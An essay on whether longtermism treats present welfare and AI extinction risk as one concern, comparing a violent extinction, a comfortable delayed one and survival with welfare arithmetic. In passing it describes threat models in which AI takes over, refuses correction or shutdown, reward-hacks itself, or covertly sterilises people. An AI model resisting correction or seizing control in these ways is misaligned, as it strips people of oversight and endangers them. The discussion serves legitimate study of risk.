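# Present human welfare and existential risk from AI: does longtermism make them one concern?

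## What is being compared, and what would treating it as one concern mean?

Computer scientists, economists and philosophers now take seriously the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Philosophers have discussed it largely in connection with longtermism, the view that making the distant future go better is a key moral priority today. Extinction would end humanity's future, so longtermists tend to rank it among the worst things that could happen. Many other people fear it simply because they and everyone they know would die. The difference between these worries is easy to miss, but it becomes clear when we ask how long, and how well, people would live before extinction.

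Three imagined futures make the comparison concrete. In the comfortable case, people alive now live well for some decades, and then humanity goes extinct. In the violent case, AI systems kill everyone within a few years. In the survival case, humanity, or descendants it would endorse, survives for a very long time.

None of these is a forecast, but both kinds of extinction have counterparts in technical work. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) describe two routes to extinction after AI systems take over the world's main decisions ("p(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability of such a catastrophe). In the first, the AI is misaligned from the start, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and extinction may follow at once. In the second, the AI serves people well for a time and the harm comes later, for example through side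 effects of very fast growth that build up unnoticed and the AI then refuses to correct. A generation that lived and died during those good years would be close to the comfortable case.

The worry about lumping the two extinctions together runs in four steps.

1. The comfortable case and the violent case lose the same long future.
2. For the roughly eight billion people alive now they differ enormously, since one gives them decades of good life and the other a violent death within a few years.
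3. If the long future would have held far more welfare than those decades, anyone who ranks outcomes by long-run value alone will put the two extinctions close together, and both of them far below the survival case.
4. So a single label for both hides something that matters.

The claim about the lost future is fairly secure. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, makes the same point, arguing that if humans died out some decades from now anyway, that would "wash out" the long-run effect of saving them this decade. But the comparison only works if whatever follows humanity is the same in both cases. If one extinction left behind a civilisation of AI systems with good lives and the other left nothing, their long-run values could differ a great deal. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a comment on Hutchinson's post, expects AI to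 settle space in nearly every future where it disempowers humanity (where people permanently lose control over their future).

"Close together" is a statement about proportion. Let P be the value of the good decades that present people get in the comfortable case and miss in the violent one, and let F be the value of the long future. Suppose for simplicity that present people do equally well in the comfortable and survival cases. Moving from the violent case to the comfortable one then covers P/(P + F) of the distance from the violent case to survival, which is about a tenth of one per cent if F is a thousand times P. But P is still decades of life for billions of people, and it is small only relative to F. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) say that their claims are comparative, and they deny believing that the benefits available in the near future are small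 in any absolute sense. They do think F is very large, and even the smallest scenario they tabulate has about a hundred trillion future lives.

The conclusion about labels is the least secure part. A longtermist can accept everything said about the eight billion and still reply that a label does not need to reflect a difference that affects no decision. Answering this requires finding a judgement or choice that would change if the two extinctions were treated separately.

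The pair is also hard to interpret because it varies three things at once: when people die, how they die, and how well they live beforehand. Someone who finds the violent case much worse may be reacting to the lost decades, the killing, or the fear and misery of the last years. Changing one feature at a time would help to tell which. Everyone might die painlessly in their sleep next year, which keeps the early date without the violence. Or everyone might live well for forty years and then be massacred, which keeps the violence but delays it. The comfortable case does not specify whether humanity ends because the last generation has no children or because something kills it.

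### Longtermism, existential risk and two ways of counting

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) attributes the definition of longtermism given above to the view's recent proponents. The word "a" in that definition is important because it leaves room for other moral concerns. A longtermist might support AI safety research partly for the sake of people born in the year 3000, and still hold that the violent case is far worse than the comfortable one because of what it does to people alive today.

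Strong longtermism is the more demanding view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices. A strong longtermist with a million dollars to give away, choosing between malaria nets and research on AI safety, would decide mainly by how each affects the centuries after this one. Greaves and MacAskill split the view into a claim about value and a claim about duty. Their claim about value is that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future.

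Greaves and MacAskill use "the far future" to mean everything after some surprisingly distant date, and they suggest a hundred years from now. The good decades of the comfortable case all fall before that date, so the two extinctions are exactly tied when judged on the far future alone. Strong longtermism still counts near-future welfare in the overall total, so it does not imply that the two are equally bad. Its thesis concerns the expected merits of options at the moment of choice. A strong longtermist can say that the violent case is worse by the whole of P, but that P seldom decides which option is best.

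Longtermists usually discuss these outcomes as existential risks. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. This excludes a conventional world war, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover, but could include a permanent tyranny that kept everyone alive. Existential risk is therefore broader than extinction risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as existential endpoints separate from extinction, and reserves "AI extinction risk" for the biological end of the species. The boundaries remain disputed. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to, and one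 open question is whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. Bostrom's definition takes no account of how long or how well people live before the loss, so if nothing follows humanity, both of the extinctions compared here satisfy it equally.

The disagreement about present welfare and existential risk stems from different ways of counting people. On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, so additional good lives make it better. A future with a trillion extra happy people is therefore better than one without them, even though the people missing from the emptier future would never exist to regret it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only so far as it is better or worse for particular people, here usually those who already exist. On such a view, a couple who decide not to have a child who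 would have been happy have harmed nobody.

The two views rank the comfortable case differently. On the total view, it ranks close to the violent case, because F is missing from both. On a person-affecting view that counts only existing people, F doesn't count, so the comfortable case is as good as survival if people alive now fare equally well in both.

That last assumption may be false. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly distinguishes a person-affecting perspective from an "impersonal" one that includes all possible future generations, and works entirely within the former. He supposes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and that if superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task) arrived safely, rejuvenation medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old,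 for a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If survival would bring that, existing people who die after forty comfortable years still lose most of what they could have had. A person-affecting view then also places the comfortable case nearer to the violent one, even without counting future generations. The figure is speculative, and Bostrom offers it as an assumption of a simple model, but it shows that the person-affecting ranking depends on what survival would bring as well as on the moral theory.

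### Two meanings of "one concern"

Someone who says that present welfare and existential risk are one concern might mean that harm to people alive now and human extinction are about equally bad, which is a claim about value. They might instead mean that the same actions protect people alive now and the long future, which is a claim about practice. Either claim can be true without the other.

One way to assess the claim about value is to imagine a measure that cannot prevent extinction and can only turn the violent case into the comfortable one. If the two are about equally bad, this measure is worth very little compared with even a modest improvement in the chance of survival. On a person-affecting view, it could be one of the best things anyone ever did. Nobody is likely to face exactly this choice, but a defence against engineered pandemics might come close if AI systems were going to displace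 humanity slowly anyway.

People can reject the claim about value and still agree entirely with longtermists on what to do. In *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued that longtermists rarely reach different conclusions from thoughtful people who care about the short term, and that the differences seldom affect practice. He constructed an example in which the two would disagree. One option lifts a billion people out of poverty for certain; the other removes a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth a hundred million lives, and someone who counts only present people has no reason to prefer either. A longtermist prefers the second, because the war would also prevent future people from being born. Alexander's point is that he had to contrive the example. Almost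 nobody can rescue a billion people from poverty with certainty, and a danger that may arrive within a few decades gives everyone a reason to act. The Slow Boring article *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* likewise holds that curbing existential risk seems important without any ambitious philosophy.

Conversely, two outcomes can be equally bad for the long future and still need different remedies. Hutchinson compares extinction with another outcome that longtermists fear, a small group of people seizing lasting power through AI. A person could think these equally bad and still have to choose between them when spending money. Hutchinson notes that some measures help with both, such as a pause in AI development or protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Others mainly address extinction, such as work to counter biological weapons that AI might help someone build.

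Alexander's evidence for agreement in practice is mostly his own impression, in 2022, of what longtermists fund. In his reply, MacAskill doubted that the two groups do agree on what is best, and called any such agreement "a very fragile state of affairs", which new evidence or new money could upset. He suggested that if campaigners persuade people who care only about the present generation that AI will transform the world, those people may conclude that the benefits to themselves are vast and the risk comparatively small, and start pressing for faster development. Greaves and MacAskill, borrowing a phrase from an earlier writer, also say it would be a "surprising and suspicious convergence" if malaria nets, chosen for their near-term benefits, turned out to be the best way to improve the far future as well. The same caution applies to AI. Helping people now alive and improving the next million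 years are different enough aims that one would expect their best policies to differ somewhere, so the claim that one policy is best for both needs an argument.

In 2026 the question bears on a dispute over AI policy. Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned a roughly 10–25% chance of catastrophe in interviews while continuing to build more capable systems. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to ban advanced AI worldwide because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Bostrom replies that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that superintelligence might stop most of those deaths. He likens building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and concludes that people alive today can expect longer lives if it comes reasonably soon, even at a high risk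 of disaster. He leaves the impersonal analysis, which includes future generations, for later work.

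## How much do the two extinctions differ when lives are counted?

On the total view, the comfortable decades and the long future both consist of good years in people's lives, so they can be compared by counting those years.

The first version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, from September 2019, makes the boldest claim about how little near-term effects matter. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when evaluating actions, we can often start by ignoring everything that happens in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. Short-run effects would then do little more than break ties.

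They supported this with a simple formula. Suppose that two actions differ in value by ΔS per year, on average, over the next t years, and by ΔL per year from then until some final date T. The total difference between them is

t·ΔS + (T − t)·ΔL

Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 1% chance that civilisation lasts another billion years with a constant population. That gives an expected future of about ten million years, or 100,000 centuries. An action's total effect on the long run can therefore outweigh its total effect on this century even if its average effect per year is up to 100,000 times smaller.

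If nothing follows humanity in either extinction, ΔL is zero and the whole difference between the two is t·ΔS. The formula therefore gives no reason to ignore the forty comfortable years when comparing them. The advice to ignore the near years applies to choices where one option might change the long run.

In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill drop the sentence about ignoring the first century and no longer mention a thousand years. They say only that, where their thesis holds, one can find the near-best options by looking first at far-future effects. They kept the central claim, and Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, quote a 2023 version in which impact on the far future is still the most important feature of our actions today. Forty years is very short on this scale, although in most politics it would count as long-term planning. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad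 (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, note that familiar appeals to think long-term about climate change or poverty concern the coming decades or perhaps century, whereas longtermism is concerned with effects thousands or even millions of years away.

### The basic sum

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If each of them gets 40 more good years in the comfortable case and almost none in the violent one, the gap between the two is about 3.3 × 10¹¹ life-years, or 330 billion. (Apart from figures attributed to a named author, this sum and those below are illustrative arithmetic and not published estimates.)

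In 2013, Bostrom suggested a deliberately low estimate of 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) future lives for a humanity that never leaves Earth. At 75 years per life, either extinction would lose 7.5 × 10¹⁷ future life-years. The difference between the violent extinction and the comfortable one is less than half a millionth of that shared loss.

The same 330 billion life-years look large when considered on their own. They equal 4.4 billion lives of 75 years. If a charity saved a million children every year and each lived another 65 years, it would need about 5,000 years to add as many life-years. People may therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether the gap is enormous or negligible. Which description matters depends on the decision, because the gap's share of the lost future is relevant only when some option could also affect the long future.

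This sum leaves out the suffering caused by the violence. If the fear and pain of the last year cancelled ten good years for each person, the gap would grow by a quarter, but it would still be about half a millionth of the lost future. For the gap to reach 1% of that future, the suffering would have to cancel roughly 900,000 good years per person. Someone could hold that a violent death is that bad, but few people treat it as anywhere near that bad when they weigh ordinary risks to their own lives.

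Larger estimates of the number of future lives make the share even smaller. Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number, and their lowest is a hundredth of Bostrom's.

| Future lives lost | Source of the figure | Gap between the two extinctions, as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Greaves and MacAskill's "restricted" estimate, for about a million more years on Earth | 1 in 23,000 |
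| 10¹⁶ | Bostrom's low figure | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 10¹⁸ | Greaves and MacAskill's "low" estimate | 1 in 230 million |
| 10²⁴ | Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 1 in 230 trillion |

The main estimate depends heavily on unlikely but enormous futures. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that even a 0.01% credence in biological humans filling the Milky Way adds at least 10³² expected lives, so smaller possible futures hardly affect the total. They offer the lower figures because they sympathise with readers who don't want the argument to rest on tiny credences in speculative scenarios.

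Doubts about space travel or conscious computers, or general pessimism about humanity's prospects, are not enough to make the comfortable decades a large share of the total. As Greaves and MacAskill point out, a 50% credence that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. They also cite an estimate, based on how long our species has already lasted, that natural dangers alone would leave humanity at least 87,000 more years on average. Forty years is about 1/2,200 of that. The decades would be a substantial share only if the expected future shrank to centuries, and the most direct way to get that result is to assume that human-made dangers stay high forever.

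### How long would the rescued future last?

The survival case assumes that humanity goes on for a very long time. Preventing an AI catastrophe doesn't ensure this, because humanity would still have to survive engineered pandemics, nuclear war and dangers from future inventions. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that these remaining risks greatly reduce the value of preventing extinction for anyone who thinks they are high.

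His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same extinction hazard, r. The chance of completing the first century is 1 − r, the chance of completing the second is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the expected value of all future centuries gives

v(1 − r)/r

With a hazard of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a hazard of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

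The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If that were the extinction hazard in every future century, the formula would give an expected future of five centuries, or about 550 years counting the part of the final century that people live through. With a constant population, the 40 years of the comfortable case are about 7% of that. If the hazard were 1% a year, or 63% per century, the expected future would be about 100 years, and those 40 years would be 40% of it. A longtermist who believed this could hardly call the two extinctions nearly equal. The 2019 suggestion that we might ignore the first thousand years would also fail, because at one in six per century those years contain about 84% of the expected future.

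Thorstad uses the model to value reducing extinction risk during the present century alone. If the hazard is 20%, halving it this century raises the chance of surviving the century by ten percentage points. Surviving is worth five centuries of human life, this one and an expected four more, so the benefit is half a century. If the hazard is 2%, halving it raises the chance of surviving by only one point, but surviving is worth fifty centuries, so the benefit is again half a century. A higher hazard leaves more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to gain, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

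Eliminating this century's extinction risk is worth at most one century of human life, which is on the same scale as the difference between the comfortable and violent cases. Halving the risk is worth 50 years, while a measure certain to turn the violent case into the comfortable one is worth 40.

Thorstad then checks whether more generous assumptions restore the enormous values. He first supposes that each century is worth more than the one before, as it might be if population and living standards kept rising. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century when the hazard is 20%. If value grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth about 4.5 centuries, and it reaches nearly 50,000 centuries only when the hazard is as low as 0.2%. He also considers an action that cuts the hazard by a tenth in every future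 century. With a starting hazard of 20%, that action is worth five-ninths of a century.

The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If humanity survives this period, the risk might fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad accepts that this could rescue the longtermist argument if the period is short and the later risk is very low. He compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of death, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving, but the second is so unlikely to survive that they would do better to make their remaining days happy.

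The comfortable decades' share of the future also depends far more on how long the dangerous period lasts than on how dangerous it is today.

| Extinction hazard | Expected length of the future | Share taken up by 40 good years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year for ever | 100 years | 40% |
| 1 in 6 per century for ever | 550 years | 7% |
| 1 in 6 per century for 5,000 years, then 1 in 1,000 | 560 years | 7% |
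| 1 in 6 per century for 1,000 years, then 1 in 1,000 | 17,000 years | 0.2% |
| 1 in 6 per century for 200 years, then 1 in 1,000 | 70,000 years | 0.06% |

Thorstad doubts that the hazard will fall in the way this reply requires. Some writers expect humanity to grow wiser, but he finds that their accounts lack detail. Greater international unity, for instance, would give decision-makers a reason to protect everyone, not just their own citizens. But for a country with 5% of the world's population, this would strengthen the reasons to act at most twentyfold, and he thinks the required change is far larger.

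The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more developed argument that people should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety as they get richer, because further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments available, but objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally, but safety is a global public good, which countries tend to leave to each other to provide.

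Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates natural existential risk this century at only one in ten thousand. A small colony on Mars would offer little protection against an AI system that had taken over Earth.

Thorstad sets aside the argument most relevant here, which is that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by placing civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. If so, a humanity that survives the arrival of superintelligence may have survived most of the danger it will ever face. But AI could also prolong the danger. In Growiec and Prettner's slower route to extinction, AI systems serve people well at first, but the danger would last as long as those systems were in charge. Thorstad's objections therefore show that no one has established that the other routes lead to a safe future,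 but they leave open whether AI would lead to one.

His argument also requires considerable confidence that the hazard will stay high. Suppose someone is 90% sure that it will stay at one in six per century permanently, and gives a 10% chance that it will fall to one in a thousand after 200 years. Their expected future is about 7,500 years, and the comfortable decades are roughly half a per cent of it. A safe future would be so much longer than a dangerous one that even a modest chance of it accounts for most of the expected years. In *Technical Report*, Muñoz Morán extends the model Thorstad uses to cover more complicated patterns of risk and growth, to test how far its results depend on assumptions like these.

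### Counting later welfare for less

A discount rate can also give nearer years more weight. At 3% a year, a good year lived 40 years from now counts for about 31% of a good year now, and one lived a century from now for about 5%. If total welfare stays the same every year, the next 40 years then make up about 70% of the value of an endless future. At a 1% rate they make up about a third, and at 0.1% about 4%.

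Greaves and MacAskill admit that with such a rate their argument "would not get off the ground". Their example uses 1% a year, at which they say everything after the first hundred years would amount to about a third of what those hundred years contain. The correct figure is 58%, and the later years are a little over a third of the whole. Their point still holds, because even an infinite future after the first century would be worth less than that century.

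Economists have good reasons to discount money and goods. People in the future may be richer, so an extra hundred dollars may do less for them, and a promised benefit may never arrive. Discounting welfare itself, which philosophers call pure time preference, is different because it treats a headache next year as less bad than an equally painful one today simply because it comes later.

The main objection is that dates don't seem to matter morally in themselves. At 3% a year, one death today would be as bad as about 2.6 million deaths five centuries from now. At that rate, someone in the 1520s should have let millions of us die to save one neighbour. Greaves and MacAskill say they know of no moral philosophers, and few theoretical economists, who would defend any positive rate.

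That somewhat understates the disagreement. They cite a survey of academic experts on discounting in which 38% supported a rate between 0% and 0.1% a year. The median rate among the other experts was 1%, which is high enough to defeat the argument for strong longtermism. A minority of philosophers have also defended pure time preference, or something close to it, to resist longtermism.

One argument for discounting future lives appeals to partiality. Most people think that parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and perhaps a generation may care more about its children and grandchildren than about people a million years away. This justifies giving some extra weight to the near future, but it doesn't obviously justify a constant yearly discount rate. We have no closer ties to people born in the year 5000 than to people born in 5100, yet a 3% rate makes the earlier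 group count about nineteen times as much.

Another argument for a discount rate is practical. Without one, every future person counts fully, and if there are trillions of them, people alive now might have to give up almost everything for their benefit. Critics can reply that a limit on what morality demands would also prevent this, without treating later suffering as less bad.

Thorstad suggests that opponents of longtermism may not need pure time preference. Under a constant extinction hazard, ordinary reasoning about uncertainty already gives later benefits less weight, because people may not be there to enjoy them. A 1% yearly hazard shrinks the expected future in the same way as a 1% discount rate. Someone who uses a 2% rate partly because humanity might die out would count that risk twice if they also subtracted it separately.

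Discounting is also a poor way to express special concern for people alive now. A girl who is five today will be 45 at the end of the forty comfortable years, and a 3% rate gives a good year of her life at that age less than a third of the weight of a good year now. For the whole population, it reduces the forty years to the equivalent of about 23. Someone who wants present people to count for more has a reason to adopt a person-affecting view, which gives every year of their lives full weight.

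### A planner who chooses between growth and survival

Growiec and Prettner include both discounting and extinction in one economic model. A benevolent planner in the model decides for everyone whether to accept an AI takeover that brings very fast growth. In some scenarios, extinction follows at a fixed later date.

This can happen if the AI values only some of the things people need. Suppose it values people having food and medicine but not breathable air. As long as it cannot provide food and medicine without also providing air, people do well. Once a new technology lets it do so, it stops spending resources on the air and everyone dies. It can also happen if the AI counts as beneficial something that turns out to be deadly, such as a new addictive drug. In both scenarios, humanity is certain to survive until the date arrives and to go extinct then.

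Without discounting, the planner never accepts certain extinction in exchange for growth, however late extinction comes, because an endless future has infinite value and one that ends has only finite value. Growiec and Prettner observe that with a positive discount rate, the early gains can outweigh the later loss.

The size of those gains depends on a parameter they call θ, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Greater wealth can raise utility without limit if θ is 1 or less, but utility has a ceiling if θ is above 1. At θ = 2, for example, the ceiling is 1, and increasing consumption from ten to a hundred times the subsistence level raises utility only from 0.90 to 0.99. They consider values of θ from 0.7 to 2, prefer those above 1, and use discount rates from 0.2% to 5% a year. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. After a takeover, they expect its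 growth to approach that of computing power, which has historically been 20–30% a year.

A simplified version of the set-up shows how much the parameters matter. Suppose consumption starts at ten times subsistence and a takeover raises growth to 25% a year until everyone dies on a known date. The table gives the earliest extinction date at which the planner would prefer the takeover to endless ordinary growth. These dates are illustrative calculations, not Growiec and Prettner's results.

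| Discount rate | θ = 1 (no ceiling on utility) | θ = 2 (ceiling on utility) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a year | 235 years | 2,330 years |
| 3% a year | 27 years | 98 years |
| 5% a year | 19 years | 57 years |

In each cell, the planner prefers extinction on the date shown to survival. In the harshest combinations, the planner accepts extinction before many people alive today would have died anyway. At 3% with θ = 1, everyone is dead after 27 years, although the average person could otherwise have expected to live about 40 more. The planner regards them as compensated by growth, which by then has made them more than 800 times richer. Few people would agree to die thirteen years early on those terms, which is a reason to doubt the assumption that utility has no ceiling. If people start out richer, the dates are later, because growth then has less to add.

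Growiec and Prettner conclude from their calculations that, with the values of θ they think realistic, the planner would give up a great deal to reduce extinction risk, and might refuse to build transformative AI if the risk could not be brought to zero. They warn that the usual measure of how people trade consumption between years may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat the risk of its own extinction.

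### The value of a chance to escape

The comfortable case ends in extinction by definition, but the people living through it couldn't be certain of that. They might have decades to notice the danger and try to prevent it. Longtermists therefore have a reason to care about those decades regardless of how pleasant they are.

Greaves and MacAskill call the non-existence of humanity a "persistent state", meaning that once the world is in it, it will probably stay there for an extremely long time. The chance that humans would evolve again is minuscule. The violent case puts the world into that state within a few years, while a slow catastrophe leaves people alive in the meantime, and they can sometimes benefit from a lucky event. Growiec and Prettner describe one in which the AI that runs the world stops working, for example because it alters itself to receive unlimited reward without doing anything.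 Unlike people killed decades earlier, those still alive could then try to rebuild with their own labour, perhaps from a primitive level and amid violent conflict, though they might fail.

Suppose the comfortable decades give humanity a one in a thousand chance of escaping extinction and reaching the long future. On Bostrom's low figure, that chance is worth 7.5 × 10¹⁴ life-years, more than 2,000 times the value of the decades themselves. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, it is worth about 23 times as much as the decades.

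If the decades are one part in 2.3 million of the lost future, as in the earlier sums, then a 1 in 2.3 million chance of gaining that future is worth as much as the decades. The more the long future outweighs the lives of present people, the smaller the chance of escape a longtermist needs to have a strong reason to prefer the comfortable case. Only someone practically certain that escape was impossible could treat the two extinctions as equal for the long run.

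Such certainty has some support from Growiec and Prettner, who expect any AI takeover to be irreversible because a system that controls the world's main decisions would not let people switch it off or change its goals. Whether humans could recover from disempowerment is uncertain and probably depends on the kind of AI system. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of recovery would be very large by the standards of longtermist philanthropy. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety would lower existential risk by at least one in 100,000, although they concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports such figures. At that rate, with no diminishing returns, a reduction of one in a thousand would cost $100 billion.

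Spending $1 billion for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe can seem fanatical when the same money would almost certainly help many people now, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the later paper explains. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as one of the most pressing objections to their view. The objection is stronger for a chance of one in two million. A longer period under AI control might also lead to something worse than extinction, such as lasting, widespread misery, and a longtermist would have to subtract that risk from the value of waiting.

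The value of escape also depends on the assumptions that made the decades important. If the extinction hazard stays at one in six per century forever, a one-in-a-thousand chance of escape is worth only about half a year of human life, and the chance would have to reach 7% to match the forty good years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, even certain escape would be worth less than the forty good years, because everything after them is worth less than half as much as they are.

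A longtermist who prefers the comfortable case for its chance of escape may still care little about the comfort itself. If we count life-years using Bostrom's low figure, forty years of hunger and fear with a one in a thousand chance of recovery have far more expected value than forty happy years that certainly end in extinction, even if each miserable year is as bad as a happy year is good. Most people choosing for themselves and their children would probably prefer the happy years.

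## Is extinction bad because of the deaths or because of the lost future?

In the sums so far, every good life that never begins counts as a loss. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept all the arithmetic and still think very little is lost in the comfortable case.

The best-known argument for counting the lost future comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes:

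1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population;
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Peace is better than a war that kills 99% of people, which is better than a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, a guess psychologists have since tested. But he himself believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

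Anyone who counted only deaths would have to disagree with Parfit. With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and killing the survivors as well would add only 82 million. Parfit was thinking about what those survivors might go on to do. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years. If the survivors rebuilt, everything that has happened so far could be a tiny fraction of human history, and killing the last 1% would prevent the rest. He expected utilitarians to agree because of the lost happiness, and people who care more about science, art and moral progress to agree because most of these might still lie ahead.

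The argument depends on the survivors recovering and on the future being good. If the survivors died out over a century or two, the long future would be lost in the 99% war as well. On the second condition, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Parfit later wrote only that our descendants might make the future very good, which is a much weaker claim than that they will.

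Mogensen also explains why many people doubt that the deaths are the whole problem. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference seems to be that other people will outlive them. But two of Parfit's three outcomes involve mass killing, so we can't use them to judge how bad it would be for humanity to end without mass killing.

### An extinction that nobody minds

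Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that makes people infertile but so blissfully content that they don't mind having no children. If everyone took it, the present generation would live out happy lives and human history would then end. This extinction would not kill or even sadden anyone. Johann Frick discusses the example in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) because many people still feel that taking the drug would be terribly wrong.

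Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, puts illustrative numbers on the example. Existing people have a welfare of 10 if they all take the drug and 8 if many of them refuse. Future people would have a welfare of 10, but they never exist if everyone takes the drug. So the drug is better for everyone who exists in both outcomes. Roberts warns that the story is hard to imagine faithfully, because most people's lives would be poorer without children around and we may doubt that real well-being can come from a pill. Someone who dislikes Glover's world may therefore be objecting to the present generation's drugged contentment rather than to extinction.

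In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that makes them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and after they die there are no more people. Many readers would be tempted by this offer. Parfit thought the outcome would probably be very much worse than one with future people, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years.

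The philosopher Émile Torres describes a scenario in which a superintelligence persuades everyone that having children is wrong, perhaps with good arguments, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Torres uses this and more violent scenarios to show how differently moral theories judge extinction.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as we might distinguish dying from being dead. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct is bad if it involves suffering or involuntary early death. People disagree about whether humanity's absence afterwards matters too.

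On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. A catastrophe gets worse as it kills more people, but the last person's death adds no more to the harm than any other death. The violent case is then the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could kill more of the people alive. If people in the comfortable case freely decide to have no children and nobody suffers as a result, nothing bad has happened. Torres holds a view of this kind, as did the philosopher Jan Narveson, who concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going.

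Some comfortable cases are still harmful. An AI system that secretly sterilised everyone would do something terrible to the people who wanted children. If something killed the last generation after forty good years, an equivalence theorist would count those deaths in full. Children born during those decades would die young, just as today's children would in the violent case.

Equivalence theorists also disagree about painless killing. If an AI killed everyone instantly and without warning, nobody would feel fear or pain. Most philosophers would still count this as a disaster because death takes away good years that people would have had. But followers of Epicurus, who taught that death can't harm us because we are not there to experience it, might find little wrong with it. They would not count the lost decades as a harm, so they would think a violent extinction bad only because of the fear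 and pain it caused.

On a further-loss view, being extinct is itself a loss, on top of any suffering and deaths. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought there was nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Both extinctions compared here involve this further loss, and the violent one also involves killing.

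The comfortable and violent cases are almost equally bad only if humanity's absence is a vast further loss, as in the earlier sums. If that absence is only as bad as ten billion early deaths, the comfortable case is a little over half as bad as the violent one, which adds 8.2 billion early deaths.

Pro-extinctionists believe that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. Mogensen cites Todd May, who thinks we should take seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable because people inflict so much suffering on animals. Pro-extinctionists would rank the comfortable case above survival, but most would still be horrified by the violent case. Benatar accepts extinction only if it happens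 because people stop having children, and he rejects killing. Only a few radicals have called for killing everyone.

### What could people reasonably object to?

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism to reach a verdict close to the equivalence view. On Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each objection to a principle must come from an individual and concern how the principle would affect that person. Adding up small benefits to many people is not enough to defeat one person's serious complaint.

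Finneron-Burns considers a principle that would permit human extinction and asks what grounds anyone could have for rejecting it. She examines four:

1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
3. It would cause existing people pain or early death.
4. It would cause existing people psychological trauma.

She rules out the first because people who never exist cannot be worse off, and so have no complaint. She rules out the loss of civilisation because, although it may be sad that nobody will ever read Shakespeare again, this does not burden any particular person. If people alive today are distressed by the prospect, their distress does count, but as a psychological harm.

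Pain, early death and trauma are therefore the only objections that count. They are enough to make the violent case wrong. But if extinction imposed no involuntary harm on people already alive, nobody could reasonably reject a principle allowing it, and so it would not be wrong. Extinction through Glover's drug would be permissible as long as everyone took it willingly. The comfortable case might still be wrong if people knew extinction was coming and despaired.

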